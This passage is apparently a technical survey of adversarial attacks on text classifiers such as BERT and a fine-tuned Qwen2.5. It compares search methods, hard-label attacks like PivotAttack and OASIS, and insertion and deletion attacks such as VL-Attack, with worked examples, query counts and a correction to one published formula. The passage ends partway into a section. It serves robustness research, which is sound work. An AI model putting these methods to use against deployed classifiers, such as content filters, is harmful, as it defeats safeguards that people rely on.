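Unlike a greedy attack, a genetic algorithm doesn't commit to each swap. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, the version by Alzantot and colleagues (2018) keeps 60 partly edited texts at a time and runs for at most 20 rounds. In each round, it replaces a random word in every text with the best available substitute. It then chooses pairs of parent texts, favouring those that have lowered the victim model's confidence most, and builds a child from each pair by taking each word from one parent or the other at random. For example, "The film is really fantastic" and "The movie is truly fantastic" could produce "The film is truly fantastic". With 50 substitutes per word, the search can take 60,000 queries.

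Particle swarm search, which Zang and colleagues (2020) applied to text, also follows 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. For each text, it generates every possible one-word change and samples one of them. It then mixes the result with the best versions found so far of that text and of any text. Because it considers every word of every text, attacking a 20-word review can take up to 1.2 million queries.

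Yoo and colleagues compared these methods fairly by giving each one the same substitutes and constraints. The table shows their results against BERT on Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. HowNet and WordNet are databases that group words by meaning. The constraints also differed somewhat between the HowNet and WordNet tests.

| Search method | Success with HowNet | Queries | Success with WordNet | Queries |
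|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 72.3% | 279 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy over all words | 93.2% | 3,668 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3% | 11,015 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The genetic algorithm used three to six times as many queries as a plain greedy search and still did worse. Particle swarm search had the highest success rate, but with HowNet it used 171 times as many queries as deletion ranking to gain less than five percentage points. Across all of Yoo and colleagues' experiments, it used about six times as many queries as beam search for an average gain of 1.2%, excluding one outlier. They recommend importance ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise.

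The choice of substitutes mattered more than the search method. Deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of reviews with HowNet but only 54.3% with WordNet, and no search method closed that gap. Compared with a random order, ranking raised the success rate by almost 20 points with HowNet, but with WordNet it added only 0.4 points and doubled the number of queries.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

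There is some theory about when a greedy search should do well. To keep it simple, suppose the attacker has fixed one substitute for each word in advance, so the only choice left is which set $S$ of positions to change. Let $G(S)$ be the resulting fall in the victim's confidence. The function $G$ is submodular if an edit never helps more after other edits than it would have helped before them:

$$G(S \cup \{i\}) - G(S) \;\ge\; G(T \cup \{i\}) - G(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T.$$

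If extra edits also never reduce $G$, a greedy search that makes $k$ edits, choosing the best one each time, achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest gain that any $k$ edits could achieve. At each step, adding the best $k$ edits together would close the gap between the search's gain so far and that largest gain. Because returns diminish, at least one of those edits would close at least $1/k$ of the gap on its own, and the greedy search picks an edit at least as good. After $k$ steps, the gap is therefore at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of its original size, which is less than $1/e$.

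Lei and colleagues proved in 2019 that some neural text classifiers meet this condition under simplifying assumptions. Even for those classifiers, the guaranteed 63% of the best possible fall may not be enough to change the label. The guarantee also doesn't cover TextFooler, which decides at the start what order to edit the words in, instead of looking for the best edit at each step.

The condition fails when edits work only in combination. Take an invented classifier that reads "A dull and tedious film":

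| Changes | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 95% |
| "dull" to "slow" | 94% |
| "tedious" to "lengthy" | 94% |
| "film" to "picture" | 90% |
| "film" and either adjective | 88% |
| both adjectives | 20% |

Either adjective alone is enough to maintain the classifier's prediction, so changing only one has almost no effect. Changing "tedious" gains 1 point by itself but 74 points once "dull" has changed. A greedy search with two swaps changes "film" first and gets stuck at 88%. A beam search of width 2 also keeps one of the adjective swaps, then finds the successful pair. Reviewers often repeat a judgment, so this redundancy is probably common in long reviews.

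### Attacks that see only the label

This example is even harder for a hard-label attacker, because the victim returns "negative" for every single-word change, so the attacker can't rank the words. Most hard-label attacks therefore start with a heavily altered text that already fools the victim, then reverse as much of the alteration as possible.

In 2023, Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *SSPAttack*, described a simple attack of this kind. It replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. Then it repeats two steps:

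1. It puts each original word back on its own and checks whether the altered text still fools the victim. Among the words that pass, it restores those that improve the similarity score most first, and continues until another restoration would bring back the correct label.
2. For each word that is still different, it samples five synonyms to find one that works, called the anchor. It then looks among the synonyms that are closer to the anchor than to the original word, and takes the one most similar to the original that still fools the victim.

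Restoring original words is the closest equivalent in text to moving towards the boundary between two labels. But the path depends on the order in which the attack restores them, and the attack can end up with a poor set of changes that it can't reduce one word at a time.

A success rate means little for this kind of attack unless the edits are limited. On film-review sentences, swapping in random synonyms alone cut BERT's accuracy from 85.0% to 1.0%. Every method in the comparison started from the same altered texts, so they differed only in how close they got to the originals. SSPAttack ended with 10.6% of the words changed, compared with 13.3% for an earlier genetic attack and 11.9% for TextHoaxer, which estimates a gradient in embedding space from the labels.

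On the other four classification datasets, TextHoaxer's texts were less similar to the originals than the genetic attack's. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument that gradient estimates are unreliable on text. Their own method, SSPAttack, doesn't always produce good English either. In one successful attack on a negative review, it changed "stupid" to "moronic", which is fine, but also "cardboard characters" to "cardboard distinctive".

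PivotAttack starts from the original text instead. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, argue that a heavily altered starting text wastes queries, because the attack has to search such a large space on its way back. PivotAttack looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that are enough to hold the prediction in place. For a candidate set $S$, it keeps those words, randomly perturbs the others and records how often the label stays the same:

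$$p_S = \Pr\big(f(z) = f(x) \;\big|\; z \text{ keeps every word in } S\big).$$

The set grows one word at a time until this probability is high enough. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" alone wasn't enough, but "great" and "character" together were.

Estimating $p_S$ for every candidate set would use up the queries quickly. PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machine with few pulls. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query is a pull that wins if the label stays the same. The algorithm uses its queries on the sets that are hardest to tell apart. It then replaces the pivot words with nearby synonyms and moves on to other words if queries remain, but it never inserts or deletes words.

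This reasoning has a gap, because words that are enough to keep a label in place are not necessarily words whose replacement changes it. In "A dull and tedious film", "dull" could be a pivot set by itself, yet replacing it would not change the label if "tedious" were also enough to keep it.

Liang and colleagues allowed only 100 queries per text, and success rates were correspondingly low. Here are the results against BERT, where the comparison is the best of seven other hard-label attacks on each dataset:

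| Dataset | PivotAttack | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Yahoo questions | 39.7% | 39.0% |
| Film-review sentences | 47.5% | 41.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5% | 16.3% |
| SST-2 (short film-review passages) | 30.6% | 27.2% |

The paper's claim that PivotAttack consistently does better is a little too strong. On Yelp it tied with the other attack, though it changed only 1.0% of the words, compared with 2.1%. PivotAttack also worked on small language models, succeeding on 32.1% of film-review sentences against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned for the task.

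It isn't clear how much the pivot words contribute. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with random words, the success rate on Yelp against an older recurrent network fell from 16.8% to 13.7%, which was still better than six of the seven other attacks. Much of the advantage may therefore come from starting from the original text, which saves the queries that other attacks use to restore words.

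*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) combines existing hard-label attacks. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so OASIS runs three in sequence. If one fails, the next starts from the original text with the remaining queries. The total budget is 1,000 queries, at most 10% of the words may change, and the similarity score must be at least 0.9.

Chen and colleagues chose the sequence by testing candidates against BERT on 100 film-review sentences, looking for a high success rate and few changed words. They call an exhaustive test impractical, but seven attacks allow only 210 ordered sequences of three. Their search kept 30 sequences at a time for ten generations, so it may not have taken much less computation than testing all 210. They then used the chosen sequence unchanged on other datasets and models.

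Against DistilBERT, OASIS succeeded on 75.1% of Yelp reviews, compared with 73.9% for HQAAttack, the first attack in its sequence. On Yahoo questions the lead was larger, 61.2% against 55.6%. Against the trained version of Qwen2.5, OASIS beat the best alternative by 0.4 to 2.9 points on the four datasets. Combining attacks helps, but a single good attack seems able to achieve most of the same successes. Some odd texts also met the quality limits, including one that begins "coldly are now two signs that".

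OASIS keeps the length fixed too. Like PivotAttack, it measures the perturbation rate as the Hamming distance divided by the number of words, and Hamming distance is defined only for texts of equal length. The search methods also depend on matching positions. A genetic algorithm that picks each word from one of two parents needs parents of the same length, and SSPAttack can restore a word only if there is a known original word for that position.

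## How do insertions and deletions change the search space?

Allowing insertions and deletions as well as substitutions roughly doubles the number of texts an attack can reach with a single edit. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a single substitution can replace any token with any of $V-1$ others, which gives $n(V-1)$ new texts.

For insertions, there are $n+1$ gaps, counting the two ends, and $V$ tokens to put in each. Some of these insertions give the same text. For example, a second "really" looks the same whether it goes before or after the first. To count every text once, always place the new token as far to the right as possible, so that it differs from the token after it. That leaves $V-1$ choices for each of the $n$ gaps in front of a token and $V$ for the gap at the end:

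$$n(V-1) + V = (n+1)(V-1) + 1.$$

Deleting one token from a text of $n$ tokens adds at most $n$ texts to the search space. The exact number is the number of runs (unbroken stretches of one repeated token), as *On the size of error ball in DNA storage channels* (2024) notes. Deleting either "very" from "a very very good film" gives the same text, so deleting one of its five tokens can produce only four different texts.

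For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, the numbers are:

| One edit | Texts it can reach |
|---|---|
| substitution | 599,980 |
| insertion | 629,980 |
| deletion | at most 20 |
| any of the three | at most 1,229,980 |

Coding theorists worked out these counts and have recently returned to them because reading data stored in DNA produces insertions, deletions and substitutions. Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi (2022), in *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter*, credit the general formula for insertions to Levenshtein. They use "Levenshtein distance" for insertions and deletions only, so a substitution counts as two edits in their papers and one here.

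*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats substitutions, insertions and deletions as one kind of edit. Its attack, Charmer, places a blank between characters and at both ends of the text, so "Hello" becomes a row of 11 slots. Each edit then changes one slot. Writing a character into a blank slot is an insertion, and blanking out a character is a deletion. The same method works for tokens. A text of 20 tokens has 41 slots with 30,001 options each (30,000 tokens or a blank), which gives 1,230,041 combinations. That is 61 more than in the table, because 41 combinations leave the text unchanged and 20 produce the same text as another insertion.

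### Several edits

An attacker who makes $k$ substitutions chooses $k$ of the $n$ tokens and a new token for each, which gives about $(nV)^k/k!$ texts when $k$ is small compared with $n$. If the attacker can also insert tokens, there are about $2n$ slots to choose from, which gives about $(2nV)^k/k!$ texts, or $2^k$ times as many. Allowing deletions as well barely changes this factor, because a deletion requires choosing a place but not a new token. Replacing one insertion with a deletion therefore gives roughly $V$ times fewer texts.

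For two edits to a 20-token text with no repeated tokens, the places can be counted exactly. There are 190 ways to place two substitutions and 231 ways to place two insertions. One of each gives $20 \times 21 = 420$ combinations, but 20 of these are duplicates, since inserting a token just before a substituted one has the same possible results as inserting it just after. The total is 821, about 4.3 times the 190 for substitution alone. The table gives this ratio for up to four edits:

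| Edits | $2^k$ | Ratio for 20 tokens | Ratio for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 21.2 | 16.4 |

The argument assumes that neighbouring tokens mostly differ. Pi and Zhang (2025), in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*, prove that a text consisting of one repeated token has the fewest neighbours for any given mix of edits. In "very very very very", substituting an early word and inserting a later one can give the same text as inserting early and substituting later. For repeated tokens, the ratio is therefore only about $k+1$. In an ordinary sentence, the words between the two edits shift one place only when the insertion comes first, so the resulting texts differ.

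Allowing one more substitution enlarges the search space by far more than a factor of $2^k$. In the 20-token text, going from two substitutions to three multiplies the number of texts by about 180,000. The more important effect of insertions and deletions is to bring different texts within reach. If an attacker deletes one token and inserts another anywhere, the result still has 20 tokens. A formula quoted by Bar-Lev and colleagues gives about 12 million such texts, of which only 600,000 are a single substitution away from the original. The others differ from it at between 2 and 20 positions, so a fixed-length attack might need 20 substitutions to reach a text that is two edits away. For this reason, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses edit distance to check whether a model has reproduced its training text.

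These counts also treat all 30,000 tokens as usable, although most would produce nonsense. With 50 plausible candidates for every word and every gap, one edit reaches 1,000 texts by substitution, 1,050 by insertion and 20 by deletion. The total is still about double the number from substitution alone, so an attacker who tests every option needs about twice as many queries for each edit.

The ratio could be higher in practice, because a gap may have more plausible insertions than a word has substitutes. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue this in *AdvExpander*, using the example of a question about vehicle accessories that most people don't know about. A substitution attack can replace "vehicle" with few words other than "automobile" or "car", but an attacker can expand "most people" with "whom I interviewed", "in the neighborhood" or many other phrases.

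### Reaching any text

Substitutions, insertions and deletions can together turn any text into any other. To turn a text of $n$ tokens into one of $m$, the attacker substitutes tokens wherever the two differ, up to the end of the shorter one, then inserts the missing tokens or deletes the surplus ones. This takes at most $\max(n, m)$ edits. For example, "The movie is really fantastic" becomes "A dull film" with three substitutions and two deletions. Substitution alone can't change the length, so a fixed-length attack can't turn "The movie is really fantastic" into "The movie is fantastic", however many edits it makes.

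Substitution isn't strictly necessary, since a deletion and an insertion have the same effect, but it is useful because it replaces a word in a single step. An attacker who begins replacing "fantastic" in "The movie is really fantastic" by deleting it has to pass through "The movie is really", which may fail a similarity check before the new word can be inserted.

Actual attacks reach far fewer texts than the three types of edit allow. Guo and colleagues write that their method can in theory reach adversarial examples at any edit distance, and so covers the full set of candidates. But in their experiments they cap the number of edits at 30% of the number of tokens, so a 20-token text gets at most six edits and the output has between 14 and 26 tokens. The attack also skips any step that takes the similarity score below 0.5, and uses a masked language model to limit which tokens it considers.

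The number of steps is only an upper bound on the edit distance, because steps can cancel out or affect the same word. Here are some pairs of steps starting from "The movie is fantastic":

| Steps | Result | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| insert "really", then delete it | The movie is fantastic | 0 |
| insert "really", then change it to "truly" | The movie is truly fantastic | 1 |
| insert "really", then change "movie" to "film" | The film is really fantastic | 2 |

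The attack by Guo and colleagues could waste steps like this, because it chooses the type of edit at random each time. Li and colleagues allow only one edit per position, partly to avoid merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then changing "Seattle" to "Boston".

### Positions that move

Many attacks store an importance ranking as a list of positions, and an insertion or deletion makes that list wrong. Suppose the ranking for "The movie is really fantastic" starts with position 5, "fantastic". If the attack first inserts "whole" before "movie", position 5 now holds "really", so the next edit changes the wrong word.

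The simplest fix is to renumber the remaining positions, which Li and colleagues do after every edit that changes the length. This corrects the positions but not the scores, which were computed on the original text. Substitution attacks have the same problem, but when the length can change, the word a planned edit targets may also have disappeared. For example, once "New York" has become "Seattle", a planned substitution for "York" has nothing to replace.

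Recomputing the ranking after every edit avoids both problems but takes many more queries. Charmer, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, does this by testing all $2n+1$ slots each time. They mention news texts of up to 844 characters, and one ranking for a text of that length takes 1,689 queries.

Genetic algorithms have a different problem, because they mix two parent texts position by position. Take these parents:

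| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | The | film | is | really | fantastic | |
| Parent B | The | whole | movie | is | really | fantastic |

Taking the first three words from parent A and the rest from parent B gives "The film is is really fantastic", which repeats "is". The attacker can avoid this by first aligning the parents, with a blank in A opposite "whole". Mixing them then gives sensible texts such as "The whole film is really fantastic". The table used to compute edit distance also provides such an alignment without any queries.

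But the best alignment isn't always unique. Pairing "film" with "whole" and putting the blank opposite "movie" has the same edit distance, and it allows "The film movie is really fantastic". An attacker needs a rule for breaking ties, such as preferring to pair words with similar meanings. Particle swarm search also mixes texts, so it needs to align them and break ties in the same way.

Insertions and deletions shift the position of the text that follows them, which is a problem for defenders too. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that a common way of proving that no substitution can change a prediction assumes a fixed-length input, so it can't handle insertions and deletions.

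### Filling a gap and emptying one

An attacker replacing a word can find substitutes in a thesaurus or an embedding space, but an insertion has no original word to look up. The attacker also can't use the common filter of matching the original word's part of speech. Without another source of candidates, the attacker would have to consider all 630,000 possible insertions in the 20-token text. Attackers usually get candidates from a masked language model, which can suggest words for an empty position.

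Those suggestions fit the sentence, but they may change its meaning more than words from a synonym list would. For example, both "truly" and "hardly" fit the gap in "The movie is ___ fantastic", but inserting "hardly" reverses the meaning even though every original word remains.

Gaps are also awkward to rank. An attacker can measure a word's importance by removing it and watching the output, but has to insert something to test a gap. Charmer inserts a space, which readers are unlikely to notice. No word is equally neutral, and a test word may affect the prediction through its own meaning. The attack by Guo and colleagues avoids this by using the special blank token that the victim model has learned to ignore.

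Deletion needs no candidate words and has few options to test, but it can only remove information. A substitution can replace an important word with a synonym, whereas a deletion preserves the meaning only if the word was redundant. Removing "really" from "The movie is really fantastic" keeps the meaning, but removing "not" from "The movie is not good" reverses it. The words that matter most to a classifier often matter most to readers too, so the deletions most likely to fool the classifier often change the meaning as well.

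Insertions and deletions are more likely than substitutions to change a text's correct label, which limits how much an attacker can gain from the larger search space. Shao and colleagues think this explains why insertion and deletion are much less common than substitution, even though together they allow more varied changes.

### What "variable" refers to

Changing the number of words is not the same as changing the number of tokens, and neither is the same as changing how many words an attack edits. The table shows the difference for BERT's word pieces, starting from "The small bird":

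| Output | Number of words | Number of word pieces | Words edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The flightless bird | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A small fish | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Replacing a one-piece word with "flightless", which BERT splits into two pieces, adds a piece but no word. An attack on word pieces can also add a word without adding a piece, by replacing the continuation piece "less" with the separate word "less". Guo and colleagues edit word pieces, so their attack can change the number of pieces directly, which usually, but not always, changes the number of words too.

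The Reversible Jump Attack, by Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), varies only the number of edited words. The name comes from a statistical method for sampling from a distribution over vectors of different lengths. In this attack, the vector is the list of substitutions, and the text always keeps its original number of words. The attack is score-based and works as follows:

1. It deletes each word of the original text in turn to score its importance, which Ni and colleagues call saliency.
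2. It proposes to change one more word or to restore one. If $l_1$ is the total saliency of the words already changed and $l_2$ that of the others, it proposes a restoration with probability $e^{l_1}/(e^{l_1} + e^{l_2})$. With $l_1 = 0.5$ and $l_2 = 1.5$, this is 27%.
3. It picks the word at random. For a new change, it also picks a random substitute from the words that both a masked language model and a thesaurus suggest.
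4. It accepts or rejects the proposal at random. The chance of acceptance is higher if the new text lowers the victim's confidence in the correct label or is more similar to the original, and it also depends on how likely the attack would be to propose the reverse step.

In the experiments, this cycle runs up to 1,000 times, and the attack keeps the successful text with the highest similarity score. The attack sometimes accepts a worse text, which lets it escape dead ends that would stop a greedy search. A second procedure then tries to restore more of the original words and find better substitutes for the rest.

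In the main example, the victim model correctly labels "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers" as negative, but replacing "because" with "as" changes the label to positive. "Because" has a saliency of only −0.1, so an attack that followed the importance ranking would have tried it near the end. A ranking-based attack in the same comparison changed "not", "movie" and "hate" and still failed.

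The saliencies in that example add up to about 50. With numbers that large, the formula in step 2 would almost never propose restoring "because" once it had changed, so the published scores may be on a different scale from the ones the attack uses. Ni and colleagues also describe an earlier sampling attack by Zhang and colleagues (2019) that inserts and removes words, so sampling doesn't require a fixed length.

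The perturbation rate also becomes ambiguous when the length can change. Ni and colleagues count each substitution, insertion or removal as one modified token, which they need to do to compare their attack with others that insert. Li and colleagues count some merges as two. The rate further depends on whether the count is divided by the original or the final length. Five insertions in a 20-word text are 25% of the original length but 20% of the final length, and 25 insertions would be 125% of the original.

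Dividing the edit distance by the original length is probably the clearest convention, because it doesn't depend on the order of the attack's edits. It still counts inserting a phrase such as "whom I interviewed" as three edits, although the attacker chose the phrase as a unit and readers take it in as one addition.

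## How can gradients choose what to insert and delete?

A gradient describes the effect of moving an existing token's embedding, so it can't directly score a word that isn't in the text yet. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020). Their gradient-free attack inserts, deletes and substitutes words, but their white-box version only substitutes. They considered inserting a random word and taking the gradient there. That gradient is easy to compute, but it applies to the sentence with the random word in it, for which the model may already make a different prediction.

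In their experiments, gradients helped the attack more than the two extra kinds of edit did. Against a small recurrent network on IMDB, the white-box version succeeded on 99.9% of reviews with an average of 748 queries, while the gradient-free version succeeded on 98.7% with an average of 1,372. An attack that could use gradients for all three kinds of edit would therefore be attractive.

HotFlip, the character attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate the effect of an insertion or deletion, adding up one estimate for every character that shifts. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, by three of HotFlip's creators (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), compared edits chosen by gradient with random ones. Each method edited every word of a text once, and the resulting translations were scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation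 matches a reference. Averaged over three source languages, gradient-chosen substitutions lowered BLEU by 2.3 points more than random ones, but the advantage was only 0.6 points for insertions and 0.4 for deletions.

A deletion leaves only the position to choose, so a gradient has less to improve on. But an insertion offers as many characters as a substitution, so the gradient's small advantage for insertions may mean that the summed estimates are poor. The comparison is limited because every attack had already pushed BLEU below 7, which left little room for differences. Even for substitutions, the estimated and true increases in loss had a rank correlation of only 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the texts in the same order.

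### A token that the victim ignores

Guo and colleagues avoid the long sums in their attack, VL-Attack, by adding a blank token to the victim's vocabulary. When they fine-tune BERT for a task, they insert one blank at a random place in each training text and keep the label, so the victim learns to treat the blank as empty space. For example, "The ___ movie is really fantastic" and "The movie is really ___ fantastic" would both be labeled positive.

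The blank has an embedding like any other token, which gives the attacker something to compute a gradient for. An insertion becomes a substitution in two steps. The attacker places a blank in a gap, which should leave the prediction almost unchanged, then swaps the blank for a real word. Write $e(b)$ for the blank's embedding and $g_b$ for the gradient of the loss at the blank. The estimated gain from inserting word $w$ is the usual first-order estimate for a swap:

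$$\big(e(w) - e(b)\big) \cdot g_b.$$

The attack computes this for every gap and inserts the word with the highest estimate. Each placement of the blank makes a different text, so a text of 20 tokens needs 21 forward and backward passes, one per gap, whereas a search for the best substitution needs only one forward and one backward pass. The passes for different gaps can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

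Putting a blank in every gap at once could save passes, but it might also change the victim's prediction a lot, because the victim was fine-tuned on texts with only one blank each.

For deletions, Guo and colleagues compare each token with the blank. Their reasoning is that a token matters more to the prediction the less it resembles a token that the victim ignores. They score token $x_i$ as

$$\alpha_i = \big(e(x_i) - e(b)\big) \cdot g_i,$$

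where $g_i$ is the gradient at that token, and delete the token with the highest score. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every token.

The full attack repeats these steps:

1. It draws the type of edit at random from substitution, insertion and deletion.
2. It finds the best edit of that type. For a substitution or insertion, it considers only the words that a masked language model rates most likely at that position.
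3. It skips the edit if the similarity score between the new text and the original would fall below 0.5.
4. It stops when the label changes or the number of steps reaches 30% of the number of tokens in the original.

For simplicity, the victim BERT also serves as the masked language model. Fine-tuning it as a classifier may have made it worse at predicting words, so some candidates may fit their context poorly. The similarity threshold of 0.5 is also loose compared with the 0.9 used in OASIS.

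Drawing the edit type at random in the first step wastes information. All three types are scored by their predicted change in loss, so the attack could compare them and take the best edit. HotFlip makes this comparison across types. In VL-Attack, it would require running the compute-intensive insertion search at every step, which may be a reason to avoid it.

The attack can also waste steps by finding edits it has rejected. The current text determines the best edit of each type, so if the attack rejects an insertion and then draws insertion again, it will find the same one unless it keeps a list of rejected edits.

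### One sentence, two edits

An invented classifier shows how an insertion and a deletion work together. Its input is "I think the movie is really fantastic", and each word has two coordinates $(u, v)$. The classifier sums $u - v$ over the words to get a score $s$, and the probability of "positive" is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$.

"Movie" is at $(0.2, 0.3)$, "really" at $(1.3, 0.1)$ and "fantastic" at $(1.0, 0.2)$. Every other word has two equal coordinates, so it adds nothing to the score. The blank, at $(0.2, 0.2)$, adds nothing either. The score is $-0.1 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.9$, which makes the probability of "positive" 87%.

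Say the attack first draws an insertion. A blank leaves the score at 1.9 in any gap, and the gradient of the loss at the blank is $(-0.130, 0.130)$. The language model offers three candidates:

| Insertion | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "whole" before "movie" | (0.1, 1.2) | +0.143 | +0.232 |
| "still" before "really" | (0.3, 0.8) | +0.065 | +0.081 |
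| "new" before "movie" | (0.4, 0.3) | −0.013 | −0.012 |

The estimate for "whole" is $(0.1 - 0.2)(-0.130) + (1.2 - 0.2)(0.130) = 0.143$. This is the highest of the three, so the text becomes "I think the whole movie is really fantastic", and the probability of "positive" falls to 69%.

Next the attack draws a deletion. The gradient at every token is now $(-0.310, 0.310)$. The table gives the score $\alpha_i$ as Guo and colleagues print it, next to a first-order estimate of how the loss changes if the token becomes a blank. The table omits the four words with equal coordinates because they score 0 on everything.

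| Token | Printed score $\alpha_i$ | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole | +0.341 | −0.341 | −0.232 |
| movie | +0.031 | −0.031 | −0.030 |
| fantastic | −0.248 | +0.248 | +0.322 |
| really | −0.372 | +0.372 | +0.542 |

The two middle columns have opposite signs. The printed score is highest for "whole", so the attack would delete the word it had just inserted, and the probability of "positive" would go back up to 87%. If the attack instead chooses the token with the highest estimated change in loss, it deletes "really". This leaves "I think the whole movie is fantastic", for which the probability of "positive" is 40%, so the label changes to negative.

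The result has seven words, like the original, and is two edits away from it. A fixed-length attack would need three substitutions to reach the same text. The 30% cap allows at most two edits for seven words.

### The sign of the deletion score

The reversal doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Replacing token $x_i$ with a blank moves its embedding from $e(x_i)$ to $e(b)$, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

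$$\big(e(b) - e(x_i)\big) \cdot g_i = -\alpha_i.$$

Removing the token with the highest $\alpha_i$ should therefore lower the loss most, or raise it least, but an attacker wants to raise the loss as much as possible.

Other attacks measure importance in the direction of $-\alpha_i$. Like TextFooler, *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) and *ValCAT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measure the fall in the victim's score for the correct label.

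The mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the experiments. Guo and colleagues write that the choice takes into account the increase in loss, which $-\alpha_i$ estimates. Their deletions also did much better than random ones, and deleting the tokens least useful to the attacker should have done worse. But the paper links only to code for HotFlip, so readers can't check which sign VL-Attack used. Anyone reimplementing the attack should use $-\alpha_i$ or test both signs.

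### What the blank contributes

Guo and colleagues tested the blank by replacing each of its two uses with a cruder method. In one variant, they inserted BERT's ordinary mask token in place of the blank, then swapped it for a word using the same formula. In the other, they deleted a random token. The table shows the results on IMDB, where the victim's original accuracy was 90.4%.

| Attack | Attacked accuracy | Word pieces changed | Similarity score |
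|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Attack | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.87 |
| with the mask token for insertions | 5.6% | 3.9% | 0.77 |
| with random deletions | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.80 |

The blank affects the number of edits much more than the success rate. The three attacked accuracies correspond to success rates of about 96%, 94% and 91%. In a review of 200 word pieces, the full attack changes about 3, compared with 8 for the mask token and 11 for random deletion.

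Guo and colleagues expected existing tokens, such as the mask token or a second copy of a neighbouring word, to make poor placeholders for insertions because they would alter the context before the attacker had chosen what to insert. The lower similarity score with the mask token fits this explanation and supports the argument for training a special token.

The evidence is weaker for deletions because the comparison is with random choice, which is easy to beat. An attacker could instead try deleting each token and measure the true loss, which takes one forward pass per token. Using the mask token's embedding in place of the blank's in the same formula would take no extra computation. Without these comparisons, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the blank and how much from ranking the tokens at all. The table also has no substitution-only version under the same settings, so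 it doesn't show how much changing the length helps the attack.

It's also unclear how accurate the estimates are for insertions, because the training that makes the blank harmless could make its gradient less informative. If BERT learns to give the blank almost no attention, moving its embedding slightly will barely affect the loss, and the gradient will be a poor guide to the effect of inserting a real word that does get attention. A real network could have this problem, although the additive classifier in the example can't. The IMDB results suggest that the estimates are good enough to be useful on that dataset, at least in combination with the other edits.

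### Whose model can it attack?

VL-Attack is a white-box attack that requires both access to the victim's parameters and a victim that has been fine-tuned with the blank token. Someone who downloads or steals an ordinary classifier can compute all its gradients, but that classifier hasn't learned to ignore any token in its vocabulary. The attack as published therefore suits developers testing or retraining their own models much better than it suits outsiders.

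Because of this requirement, the victim also differs slightly from a standard BERT classifier. Guo and colleagues fine-tune it on texts with a blank instead of the original texts, while the reviews it later classifies have no blanks. This may not matter much, but the paper doesn't measure how the extra token affects robustness, or how closely the victim's output with a blank matches its output without one.

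An outsider with the parameters might get around this by adding one row to the embedding table, freezing everything else, and training only that row until inserting its token no longer affected the predictions. The victim would keep its original behaviour on ordinary text, so any successful example would also work on the unmodified model. Such a row may be hard to find, because inserting any token shifts the positions of the tokens after it, and the shift might change a frozen model's predictions. The outsider could also fine-tune a copy of the victim with blanks, attack the copy, and hope that the examples transfer to the original.

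### Versions without gradients

Guo and colleagues leave a gradient-free version of VL-Attack to future work. They suggest either choosing substitutes by heuristics or training a model to imitate the victim and using that model's gradients. No direct gradient-free version seems to have appeared, though several attacks do some of what it would do.

Charmer, the character attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, is the closest in design and also uses a blank to insert and delete characters. It removes all blanks before submitting the text, so the victim model never receives one and needs no special training. But this also means there is no gradient at the blank, so Charmer has to query the victim to find out what each edit does.

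Ni and colleagues' word-level attack also chooses the type of edit at random and takes insertions from a masked language model, but it needs only the victim model's output scores. Zhang and colleagues had a gradient-free attack with all three types of edit before VL-Attack appeared, so the main new part of Guo and colleagues' proposed extension was its use of a blank.

All three attacks are score-based. Attackers who see only the predicted label have fewer options. *HQA-Attack* (2024) presents the attack that OASIS runs first, which relies on the label and a list of synonyms and keeps the length fixed. The paper suggests variable-length attacks in this setting as a research direction.

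## How can an attack with only queries insert and delete?

An attacker without gradients has to query the victim model to learn how an insertion changes its output. Even a short text allows far too many insertions to test, so the attacker needs a short list of candidates and a rule for choosing among them. Score-based attacks get the candidates from masked language models, from models that write whole phrases or, when they edit single characters, from the alphabet.

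### Masking a word, a gap or a pair of words

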